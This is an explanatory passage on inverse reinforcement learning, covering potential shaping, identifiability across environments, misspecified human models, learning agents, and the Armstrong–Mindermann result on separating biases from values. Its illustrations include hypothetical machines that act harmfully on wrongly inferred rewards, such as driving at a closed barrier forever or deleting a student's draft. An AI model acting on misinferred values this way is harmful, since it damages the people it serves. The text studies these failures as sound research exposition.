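The person now collects the discounted potential of each state she enters and pays back the potential of each state she leaves. Over a whole trajectory, nearly all of these extra terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For example, her first step adds γΦ(*s*₁), and her second step, which counts γ times as much, subtracts γΦ(*s*₁). The term γ^*T*Φ(*s_T*) approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer, or is exactly zero if the trajectory ends in a state with zero potential. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where she starts. The value of every action in a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so neither the best action nor the softmax probabilities change.

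A small example makes this concrete. A driver at A, with γ = 0.9, can stay where she is or go to B. From B she goes to C, where the trip ends. Setting Φ(B) = 10 and the other potentials to zero gives a shifted reward function:

| Move | True reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Go from B to C | 1 | −9 |

Staying at A for ever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 under both sets of rewards. Leaving at once is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true rewards and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the shifted ones. She should leave at once under either set, so nobody could tell from a record of her driving which one is hers.

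### Closing the road

If the road to B is closed, "go" at A leads back to A. Under the true rewards, "go" then earns nothing and staying is still worth 0.5, so she should stay. Under the shifted rewards, each "go" earns 9 points, worth 90 in total, so a machine acting for her on those rewards chooses "go" forever. Its regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function, is 0.5, the most she could have earned.

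The 9-point loss for leaving B cancelled the 9 points gained earlier. Once the car can't reach B, the machine keeps collecting the 9 points without the later loss.

This happens because the machine stores one reward for each state and action. Skalse and Abate point out that such a table is equivalent to the full reward function only for one particular set of transition probabilities. If the machine instead stored a reward for each state, action and next state, it could apply the shaping formula to the new move. "Go" from A back to A would then earn 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the machine would correctly stay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping in this form preserves the best policies for any transition probabilities.

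But that doesn't help the observer much, because nobody had seen "go" lead from A back to A before the road closed. The data fit a reward of 0, 9 or −100 for that move equally well.

### What each behavioural model leaves undetermined

Even perfect knowledge of a person's policy leaves one free number for every state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove for maximum causal entropy. Pick any value *v*(*s*) for each state, and exactly one reward function gives both those values and the observed policy π:

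$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, *n* too few to determine the reward function. Setting every state value *v*(*s*) to zero leaves only the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which van der Laan and colleagues used as a stand-in for the reward. Cao and colleagues observe that a person with this reward function and constant state values would in effect choose without regard to the future, and that many IRL methods tacitly assume this.

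Skalse and Abate find more ambiguity when the reward can also depend on the next state. Under both softmax choice and maximum causal entropy, behaviour determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and *S'*-redistribution, which is any change that keeps the expected reward of each action the same. For example, the commuter loses 18 points on the motorway if it is clear and 38 if it jams, which averages 20. Someone who lost 20 points either way would behave exactly the same.

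Suppose a pound is worth one minute to her (*w* = 1). The motorway then has a penalty of 23 points, including the toll, and the town road has 26, so she normally prefers the motorway. Now suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam to one in two. If jams bother her, the motorway's penalty rises to 31 and she should switch to the town road. If they don't, the penalty is still 23 and she should stay on the motorway. We can't tell from her past choices whether jams bother her.

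This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment doesn't change. Skalse and Abate prove that under softmax choice or maximum causal entropy, all the reward functions that fit a person's policy rank all possible policies in the same order.

Many more reward functions fit an agent's behaviour if it always chooses optimally than if it is a softmax chooser. An observer can give the states almost any values and adjust the rewards to match, provided the same actions stay best. These reward functions agree on the best policies but can rank the others very differently. Suppose the commuter always drives through town, and there is also a free ring road that takes 40 minutes. If *w* is 3, the motorway loses her 29 points and is her second choice. If *w* is 30, it loses her 110 and the ring road is better. A softmax chooser would reveal how she ranks the two worse roads by how often she took each.

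The reward functions that fit the behaviour agree on the best policies only if the observer sees every optimal action. If the river road is just as good as High Street, the commuter may still always take High Street out of habit. An observer who assumes she chooses optimally then can't tell whether she considers the river road equally good or terrible.

### Watching people in more than one environment

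The closed road caused trouble for the machine, but it would help an observer distinguish the true rewards from the shifted ones. With the road closed, "stay" and "go" both lead back to A, so the driver's choice doesn't affect her future. If she is a softmax chooser, her preference then depends only on the immediate rewards. She would choose "stay" slightly more often than "go" under the true rewards and hardly ever under the shifted ones.

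Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. They consider two people who have the same reward function but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Each person's behaviour fits a range of reward functions, and only those in both ranges survive. If the two situations differ enough, what survives is a single reward function plus an arbitrary constant. "Enough" has a precise meaning. Take any numbers *w* and *w̃* for the states (this *w* has nothing to do with the toll), and write the second person's quantities with a tilde. The test requires that

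$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if *w* or *w̃* is the same in every state. Each side is a change to the reward function that one person's behaviour would not reveal, so the test asks whether any change other than a constant could escape notice in both.

This gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknowns for each state. The A–B–C example has four equations and six unknowns, too few equations to determine the rewards, because B and C offer no choices to observe. Cao and colleagues tried a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions, which gives 50 equations and 20 unknowns. Given one person's exact policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, their program found incorrect rewards that reproduced her behaviour almost perfectly.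 When they added the policy of a second person with a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three people in three environments. An observer who can design the environments needs few of them. With Amin and Singh's algorithm, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

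A deadline can help identify the rewards, just as a second environment can. With one decision left, the driver at A can no longer get from B to C in time, so under the true rewards she should stay and collect 0.05, but under the shifted rewards she should leave and collect 9. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify someone's rewards up to a constant by watching her choices change as time runs out, provided the reward function doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. In the A–B–C example, three decisions starting from A are enough.

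Cao and colleagues also study rewards that depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues offered a proof for this case with adversarial IRL, but Cao and colleagues find its conditions imprecise and supply exact ones. When each action has only one possible outcome, the observer can identify the rewards up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them from the same state by choosing different actions. The result extends to uncertain outcomes if each state offers at least as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states. The commuter's home fails this condition because her two actions can lead to three places: the bridge, the clear motorway and the jammed motorway.

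This is harder in practice than in the proofs. If two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the rewards. The observer also has to find people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience or surroundings, and know how patient each of them is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests what happens when the observer doesn't know the discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had its own reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of those reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors gave a reward function that fit everyone's behaviour.

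These results also assume that people discount exponentially, so that each step of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that all earlier work on identifiability shares this assumption. Some researchers had built algorithms for hyperbolic discounters, who are most impatient about short delays, but had not worked out formally what those algorithms leave undetermined.

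### Using an inferred reward function somewhere new

A reward function inferred in one environment can be badly wrong in another. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies alike, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees low regret, and a large one means that regret can be high. They prove that if the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs at or arbitrarily near distance 1 in the new environment. This is true whatever the old behaviour was, and for all three behavioural models.

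Their example is an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to end up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point on the slippery grid, so the agent would behave the same with either. If the ground dries and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

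Changing the discount factor has the same effect. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.93 in the A–B–C example, leaving at once is worth 0.93 under the true rewards and staying for ever is worth 0.71, so the driver should still leave. Under the shifted rewards, leaving is worth only 9 − 0.93 × 9 = 0.63, so she should stay. With Φ(B) = 100 instead of 10, raising γ to just 0.91 reverses the decision. However small the change in γ, some potential is large enough to reverse it.

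These worst-case results show that the data alone cannot guarantee a good outcome, but not how often a sensible algorithm would get a bad one. Nobody would pick a potential of 100 without a reason, and most algorithms favour simple or small rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that if people's true rewards tend to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple ones, the inferred rewards may well be close to the truth, provided the simple rewards that fit the behaviour don't differ greatly from one another.

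But a simple reward function that fits the behaviour can also be wrong. The logarithm of the driver's choice probabilities is one of the simplest, and it needs no large potentials. If she usually goes when the road is open, it gives "go" a higher reward than "stay". A machine using it would also keep driving at the closed barrier forever.

Restricting the allowed reward functions can reduce the ambiguity, as long as the person's true rewards fit the restriction. If rewards depend only on the state and action, a person can't dislike jams separately from taking the motorway, so the ambiguity about jams disappears. Potential shaping is still possible, however, as the closed-road example shows. Allowing only one rewarded move would rule out potential shaping too, but it would also exclude the true rewards in the A–B–C example, where two moves earn rewards.

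This ambiguity matters little for copying someone in the same setting. A navigation app that learned the shifted rewards would recommend the right route every day until the road closed. The ambiguity matters much more for forecasting what people will do under new policies. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policies change.

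Economists commonly deal with the ambiguity by fixing part of the reward function in advance, as Lee, Sudhir and Wang did, but the forecast can then depend on which part they fix. In the A–B–C example, an observer who assumes that going from A to B earns nothing recovers the true rewards and correctly predicts that the driver will stay when the road closes. An observer who instead assumes that going from B to C earns nothing has to assign a reward of 0.9 to "go" at A to explain the same behaviour, and predicts that she will drive at the barrier.

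## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

The ambiguity described so far exists even when the observer knows exactly how a person chooses based on what she wants. In practice, nobody knows this exactly. Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that real human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard behavioural models. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the person really chooses.

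*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes several ways the observer can be wrong about the person. One is to misjudge which actions are open to her. Suppose the commuter never takes the motorway because she rides a moped, which the law bans from motorways. An observer who thinks she had the choice will conclude that she hates tolls. Even deciding what counts as an action can be contentious. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, it isn't obvious that the blow reveals anything about his values.

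The observer can also be wrong about what the person knows. Someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours would infer that she wanted a walk. Similar mistakes happen when the observer doesn't see the results of a long-term plan. A web company may record a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result, so the reading looks like a hobby.

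Finally, the person may still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes a viewer who tries several film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system that treats her early choices as settled tastes will keep offering her films she no longer wants.

### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans tested how much a wrong account of planning matters. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which loses her 1 point, or wait, which has no penalty. If she works, she later receives a reward *R* for finishing, minus a tiny amount that grows each day because early submission is better. After the ninth day she can no longer get the reward. The observer knows all of this except *R*, and sees Alice wait for eight days and work on the last.

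People often care a great deal about a task and still leave it until the last minute. An optimal planner would never do this. It would write a paper on the first day if the paper was worth the effort, and otherwise not at all.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. It multiplies a reward *t* days away by 1/(1 + *kt*), a factor that falls steeply at first and then levels off. With *k* = 1, someone prefers £80 in eight days to £70 in seven, since 80/9 is 8.9 and 70/8 is 8.75. A week later she prefers £70 now to £80 tomorrow, which is worth only £40 to her. A person who discounts exponentially never changes her mind just because time has passed.

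Suppose Alice has *k* = 1, the reward arrives the day after she works, and *R* is 2.5. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every day until the ninth, which is the last day she can work. Then 0.25 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper, having put it off for eight days even though the reward is two and a half times the effort.

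Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. In the first, she plans optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. In the second, she might instead be a hyperbolic discounter, with an unknown degree of discounting. After six days of waiting, the first model gave a very high probability to *R* being less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she wrote it on day nine, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the whole sequence could fit the model only if Alice was very erratic. The second model never gave a high probability to Alice not caring.

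A machine that used the first model to manage Alice's week would have dropped the paper from her schedule on day six. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A longer deadline would have widened the gap between the two models.

The second model did better because its designers had anticipated the right bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, had already presented models of this sort, which infer the preferences of people who discount hyperbolically or hold false beliefs. In one example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she simply wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to another branch of the same shop, which was slightly closer to where she started. Hyperbolic discounting explains the detour, because it allows her to prefer the cafe from a distance and the doughnuts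 once they are a few steps away.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

A model that is wrong about a person's values may still predict her actions well, as an example from Steinhardt and Evans shows. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A model with the right goal predicts all of them if it describes her planning perfectly, but even a minor error about how she plans can easily bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that picks the more accurate model then picks the wrong values. If she could reach the goal by a shortcut, the chosen model would predict that she carries on with the boring task.

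They consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. The way someone studies, for instance, might show that she is preparing for an exam, so the model with the right goal would predict the details better. They call this reasonable but doubt that it always works, and give an example from language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected models that used this structure to predict text better than models that treated a sentence as a sequence of words. The simpler sequence models predicted text better, perhaps because the tree structure matters only in uncommon sentences. In the same way, a person's goals may affect only a few of her actions, even though those are the ones that matter most to her.

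### Which errors each model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how wrong a behavioural model can be before it gives the wrong reward function. Let *f* be the observer's model and *g* the way the person really chooses, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. The person has a true reward function *R*\*, so the observer sees the policy *g*(*R*\*). Given unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function *R_H* that explains this policy under the assumed model, so that *f*(*R_H*) = *g*(*R*\*). The model *f* is robust to misspecification with *g* if the result is always equivalent to the truth:

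$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2$$

The definition also requires that *f* and *g* differ, that *f* gives a reward function equivalent to the true one when *f* is correct, and that *f* can produce every policy *g* can. "Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

By the first standard, softmax choice tolerates many errors. The person can make mistakes in any pattern, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best action in each state most often. If the commuter takes the motorway two mornings in five for reasons that have nothing to do with softmax, the observer still learns correctly that the town road is better for her. By the stricter standard, softmax choice tolerates only a wrong value of β, and maximum causal entropy only a wrong value of its weight α. By the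 first standard, maximum causal entropy also tolerates some other errors, but Skalse and Abate found no simple way to describe them. Optimal choice tolerates no errors by either standard.

A wrong β is tolerable only if the scale of the reward function can change to compensate for the error. The commute calculations fixed that scale at a loss of one point per minute, so assuming a β of 1 instead of 0.5 lowered the inferred value of a pound from 3 minutes to 2.5. If the toll dropped to £2.20, the observer would wrongly predict that the commuter prefers the motorway.

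None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the first standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this using the distance between reward functions described earlier, which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which is about the distance between two picked at random. The same is true of the transition probabilities, even if they are wrong for only one action in one state. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to nearly the right ranking of policies, but left the question for later.

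A small error in the discount factor can lead a machine to misjudge whether someone would want a loan. Suppose borrowing £1,000 is worth 1,000 points to someone now, and repaying it with interest next year is worth −1,080. With a discount factor of 0.92, the repayment counts as −993.6 now, so she is 6.4 points better off and usually takes the loan. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from the same behaviour that the repayment is worth −1,104 points. If someone later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred rewards, the loan seems to leave her 15.7 points worse off, and a machine acting for her would turn it down. An error of only 0.02 matters here because it is multiplied by a repayment of over 1,000 points, while her net gain from the loan is only 6.4.

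If the machine had kept the wrong discount factor and faced only the same loan, the two errors would have cancelled out and it would have copied her choice. But a wrong discount factor is hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary fairly widely.

These are worst-case results, like the earlier ones on new environments. Skalse and Abate still conclude that researchers should be cautious when using IRL to find out what people want, and should check the rewards it produces.

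### How small errors in behaviour become large errors in reward

Even if a model's predictions are always close to what the person does, the reward function inferred with it can be badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove this for any behavioural model in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, including softmax choice and maximum causal entropy. Under such a model, two reward functions can produce almost the same behaviour while ranking policies in nearly or exactly opposite orders.

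The simplest case is a person who is nearly indifferent. Suppose β = 0.5, and one commuter finds the town road better by a tenth of a point while another finds it worse by the same amount. The first takes it on 51.2% of mornings and the second on 48.8%. They rank the roads in opposite order, but an error of two or three percentage points in the model is enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

Confusing them loses either commuter only a tenth of a point a morning, so the error is less serious than it sounds. It counts as total because the distance measures the loss relative to the gap between her best and worst policies, which is also a tenth of a point. Skalse and Abate agree that tiny reward functions are not very worrying in themselves, but they prove that the problem remains if the observer considers only reward functions of some fixed, larger size. Large rewards can cancel out, as the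 9 points gained and lost at B did in the earlier example, and leave the person just as indifferent. If the road then closes, the rewards no longer cancel, and the error can cause a large loss.

Near-certain choices cause a different problem, because a few unmodelled mistakes can change the estimate a lot. Suppose β is 1 and a pound is worth 5.33 minutes to the commuter, which makes the town road 10 points better. Under softmax choice, she then takes the motorway about once in 22,000 mornings. Now suppose she also ends up there by getting into the wrong lane one morning in 150. The observer's model doesn't include lane mistakes, so it treats these mornings as choices, and the estimate of *w*, the value of a pound, falls by almost a third to 3.67.

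Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they begin with a negative result of their own. For problems with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel, they show that any set of demonstrations and any assumed model leave room for a large error. They construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person has a slight bias towards exactly the actions in the demonstrations. Someone who favours a steering angle of 10.32 degrees but not 10.31 is not very realistic, and they consider the case unlikely to arise in practice.

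Their positive result rules out such people by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards, by at least some amount *c*, as the reward parameters θ vary. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. The expected error in the inferred parameters then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

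The left-hand side is the average squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the states she visits. Halving this divergence halves the limit, so better models of people should help us infer their values more accurately. Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. With several simulated biases, and with one derived from real players' behaviour, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

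The limit is looser when *c* is smaller. In the commute with β = 1, the multiplier 2/*c* is about 1.5 if the observer considers only values of *w* close to 2.5, where the commuter drives through town on 82% of mornings. If the range extends to 5.33, where she almost always drives through town, the multiplier is about 4,900 and the limit allows almost any error. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that two sets of rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged both limitations. Their result is therefore most useful where partial identifiability is not a problem and the person's choices are varied enough to be informative.

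### Options the person never considered

Suppose a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the cheaper pack contains more but has dull packaging. A shopper notices only the expensive, flashy pack and buys it. An observer who assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce errors about a person's choice set, the options she actually chooses between.

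Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The simulated person's reward depended on how much lava she crossed, how many steps she took, and whether she reached a goal worth 2 points. She demonstrated the best route on her own list of options. A simulated robot then inferred her rewards as if she had chosen from a different list, and acted on its inference. The table gives the average regret over 24 runs of each kind. Regret is relative to a robot that had her real list, so a negative number means the mistaken robot did better.

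| Is the best route on the person's list? | The list the robot assumes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of her options and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of her options and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of her options and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of her options and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors didn't change how well the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. They happened when the person's route was the worst one on the robot's list, which led the robot to conclude that she wanted the opposite of what she really wanted, such as long routes through lava. In the fourth row, the robot's list also included the routes she rejected, which were even worse, so the robot had some evidence of what she really wanted. The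 peanut shopper noticed only one pack, so there were no rejected options to provide such evidence.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a longer list of options. They caution that they drew most of the lists at random, and people don't overlook options at random. In one further test, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, which is a more realistic bias because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The best route in that grid avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person instead demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

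### When mistakes are informative

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver joining a road behind slower traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, so her behaviour doesn't show her preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted can therefore tell whether she likes speed. The commuter's occasional motorway mornings were useful for the same reason, since her choices would have given only a lower limit on *w* if she had never varied them.

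Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. They modelled eight kinds of bias by changing parts of the equation for the value of an action. An optimist, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a person with an illusion of control treats chance events as more predictable than they are. The tests used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the simulated person's bias exactly and used Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each reward function.

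When each bias was set to its most informative strength, seven of the eight led to better inferences after 30 observed actions than optimal choice did. Optimism did best. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and become less sensitive to both as the amounts grow. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that people's actual biases are helpful.

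When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a biased person as noisily rational, the results were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. A wrong model can make the observer confident in the wrong reward function, when ignoring the behaviour would have left it uncertain. But assuming the right kind of bias gave better results than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength was wrong. This fits the procrastination experiment, in which the better model also had to estimate how strongly Alice discounted. It is harder to say whether an observer can also learn the kind of bias from behaviour.

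### People who are still learning

All the models so far assume that a person's policy stays the same while the observer watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, drop this assumption. In their simplest setting, a person repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and finds out the reward of each one she takes. The observer sees only her choices. The only assumption about how she learns is that she eventually does well:

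$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R_{\text{best}} - R(a_t)\big) \le f(T), \quad \text{where } \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

*R*_best is the reward of the best action, so the left-hand side is her own regret, the total reward she has missed after *T* choices by not taking that action every time. Her regret can keep growing, but the average per choice has to shrink towards zero. Researchers call such a person a no-regret learner.

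An observer can find this person's best action simply by assuming that whatever she did last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant that does this misses at most one point more in total than she does. For example, if she has missed 100 points after 10,000 choices, the assistant has missed at most 101. When there are several states, the assistant copies her last action in each one and misses at most one extra point per state.

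The observer can't learn her full reward function in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a person who takes the same action every time. Suppose a viewer only watches thrillers. She may like nothing else, or she may like every genre equally, and she has no regret in either case. Any estimate of her rewards must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case, and watching her for longer doesn't reduce the error. If the thrillers run out, the observer doesn't know what to offer her next.

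The difficulty in this proof is the same ambiguity that arises for anyone who chooses optimally. It does not come from the viewer's learning, because she never makes a mistake or changes her behaviour. Assuming only that a person ends up doing well does not remove the ambiguity.

A stronger assumption does make her rewards identifiable. Suppose she chooses by softmax using her current estimate of each reward, and her estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then count how often she has taken each action and convert the frequencies into rewards:

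$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \text{average of } \log p_t \text{ over all actions}\Big) + \text{constant}$$

If β is 1 and she has watched thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, the observer estimates that a thriller is worth 1.25 points more to her than a comedy, and a comedy 0.69 points more than a documentary. Her early experiments distort these frequencies less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero, at a rate that depends on how fast she learns and how often she takes her least favourite action. The observer must know β, and she must have tried every genre at least once.

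This works because a softmax chooser never stops taking worse actions sometimes, however much she has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that softmax choice is not a model of how people explore. A real viewer might try documentaries twice, decide she dislikes them and never watch another. The formula would then lower the reward it gives documentaries with every thriller she watched, even though her opinion of documentaries hadn't changed.

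## Whether biases and values can be learned together

The procrastination experiment worked because its designers guessed that Alice might discount hyperbolically. Guessing the wrong bias can be as bad as ignoring bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so ideally the observer would infer them from behaviour, along with the reward function.

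### Splitting a policy in two

A planner is the process, biases included, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

$$p(R) = \pi$$

where *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the policy. Softmax choice is one planner and Alice's hyperbolic discounting is another. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so a shortage of data is not the difficulty. She has to work out both *p* and *R* from π.

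This problem has too many solutions, because every reward function fits every policy. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever reward function the planner receives. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the proof is trivial, but it applies to real cases. Suppose the chess champion Garry Kasparov moves his queen to d3 when d4 would have been stronger. He may want to win and have made a small mistake, or he may want to lose and be so bad at losing that he missed all the moves that would have thrown the game away. Watching more games won't settle which is true, because a player who wants to win and is brilliant at it makes the same moves in every position as one who wants to lose and is hopeless at it.

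Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate. Applied to the commuter, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the same policy from any reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drives through town anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
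| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

If a machine accepted the first pair, it would have no reason to help her. If it accepted the second, it would never find a mistake to correct, and if it accepted the third, it would try to stop her from doing anything she now does.

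Watching the commuter in new environments could narrow down the ambiguities described earlier, such as potential shaping, but it doesn't help separate her biases from her values. If the planner *p* and reward function *R* explain her behaviour, so does −*R* paired with a planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then plans as *p* would. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment she could enter.

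### No safe default

A machine that can't tell what someone wants might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the answer is. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that there isn't one. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Reg is the regret of a policy under a given reward function. The right-hand side is half the maximum regret over all policies and reward functions.

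The reason is that the best policy under a reward function *R* is the worst under its negative, −*R*. The machine's regret under *R* is its distance from the best policy, and its regret under −*R* is its distance from the worst. The two regrets always add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one is half the gap or more. Suppose one road is worth 1 to the commuter and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it always picks the town road, it may lose 2 points a trip. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average either way, which is the best it can guarantee.

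Like the earlier worst-case results, this one doesn't establish how likely a large loss is. The observer can estimate that only with some idea of which explanations are more probable.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. They prove that the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

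The proof starts from the fact that no pair can be much simpler than the policy it explains, because anyone who has a program for the planner and the reward function can produce the policy by adding an instruction to run one on the other. A degenerate pair needs little more than the policy. One such pair consists of a program for the policy, a line that gives 1 point to whatever action the policy picks, and a short search for the highest number. Its total length is within a small constant of the shortest possible explanation. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little, so "wants to win and plays well" is about as simple as "wants to lose and plays badly". In a talk on the result, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to treat people as fully rational, so that every decision of their lives was the best one available.

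How much this result proves depends on a number, *c*. A program's length varies with the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which converting any pair into a degenerate one adds at most *c* to its length, and *c* seems "intuitively low enough". The result is a theorem for any language that meets this requirement, but which languages are reasonable is an old open question.

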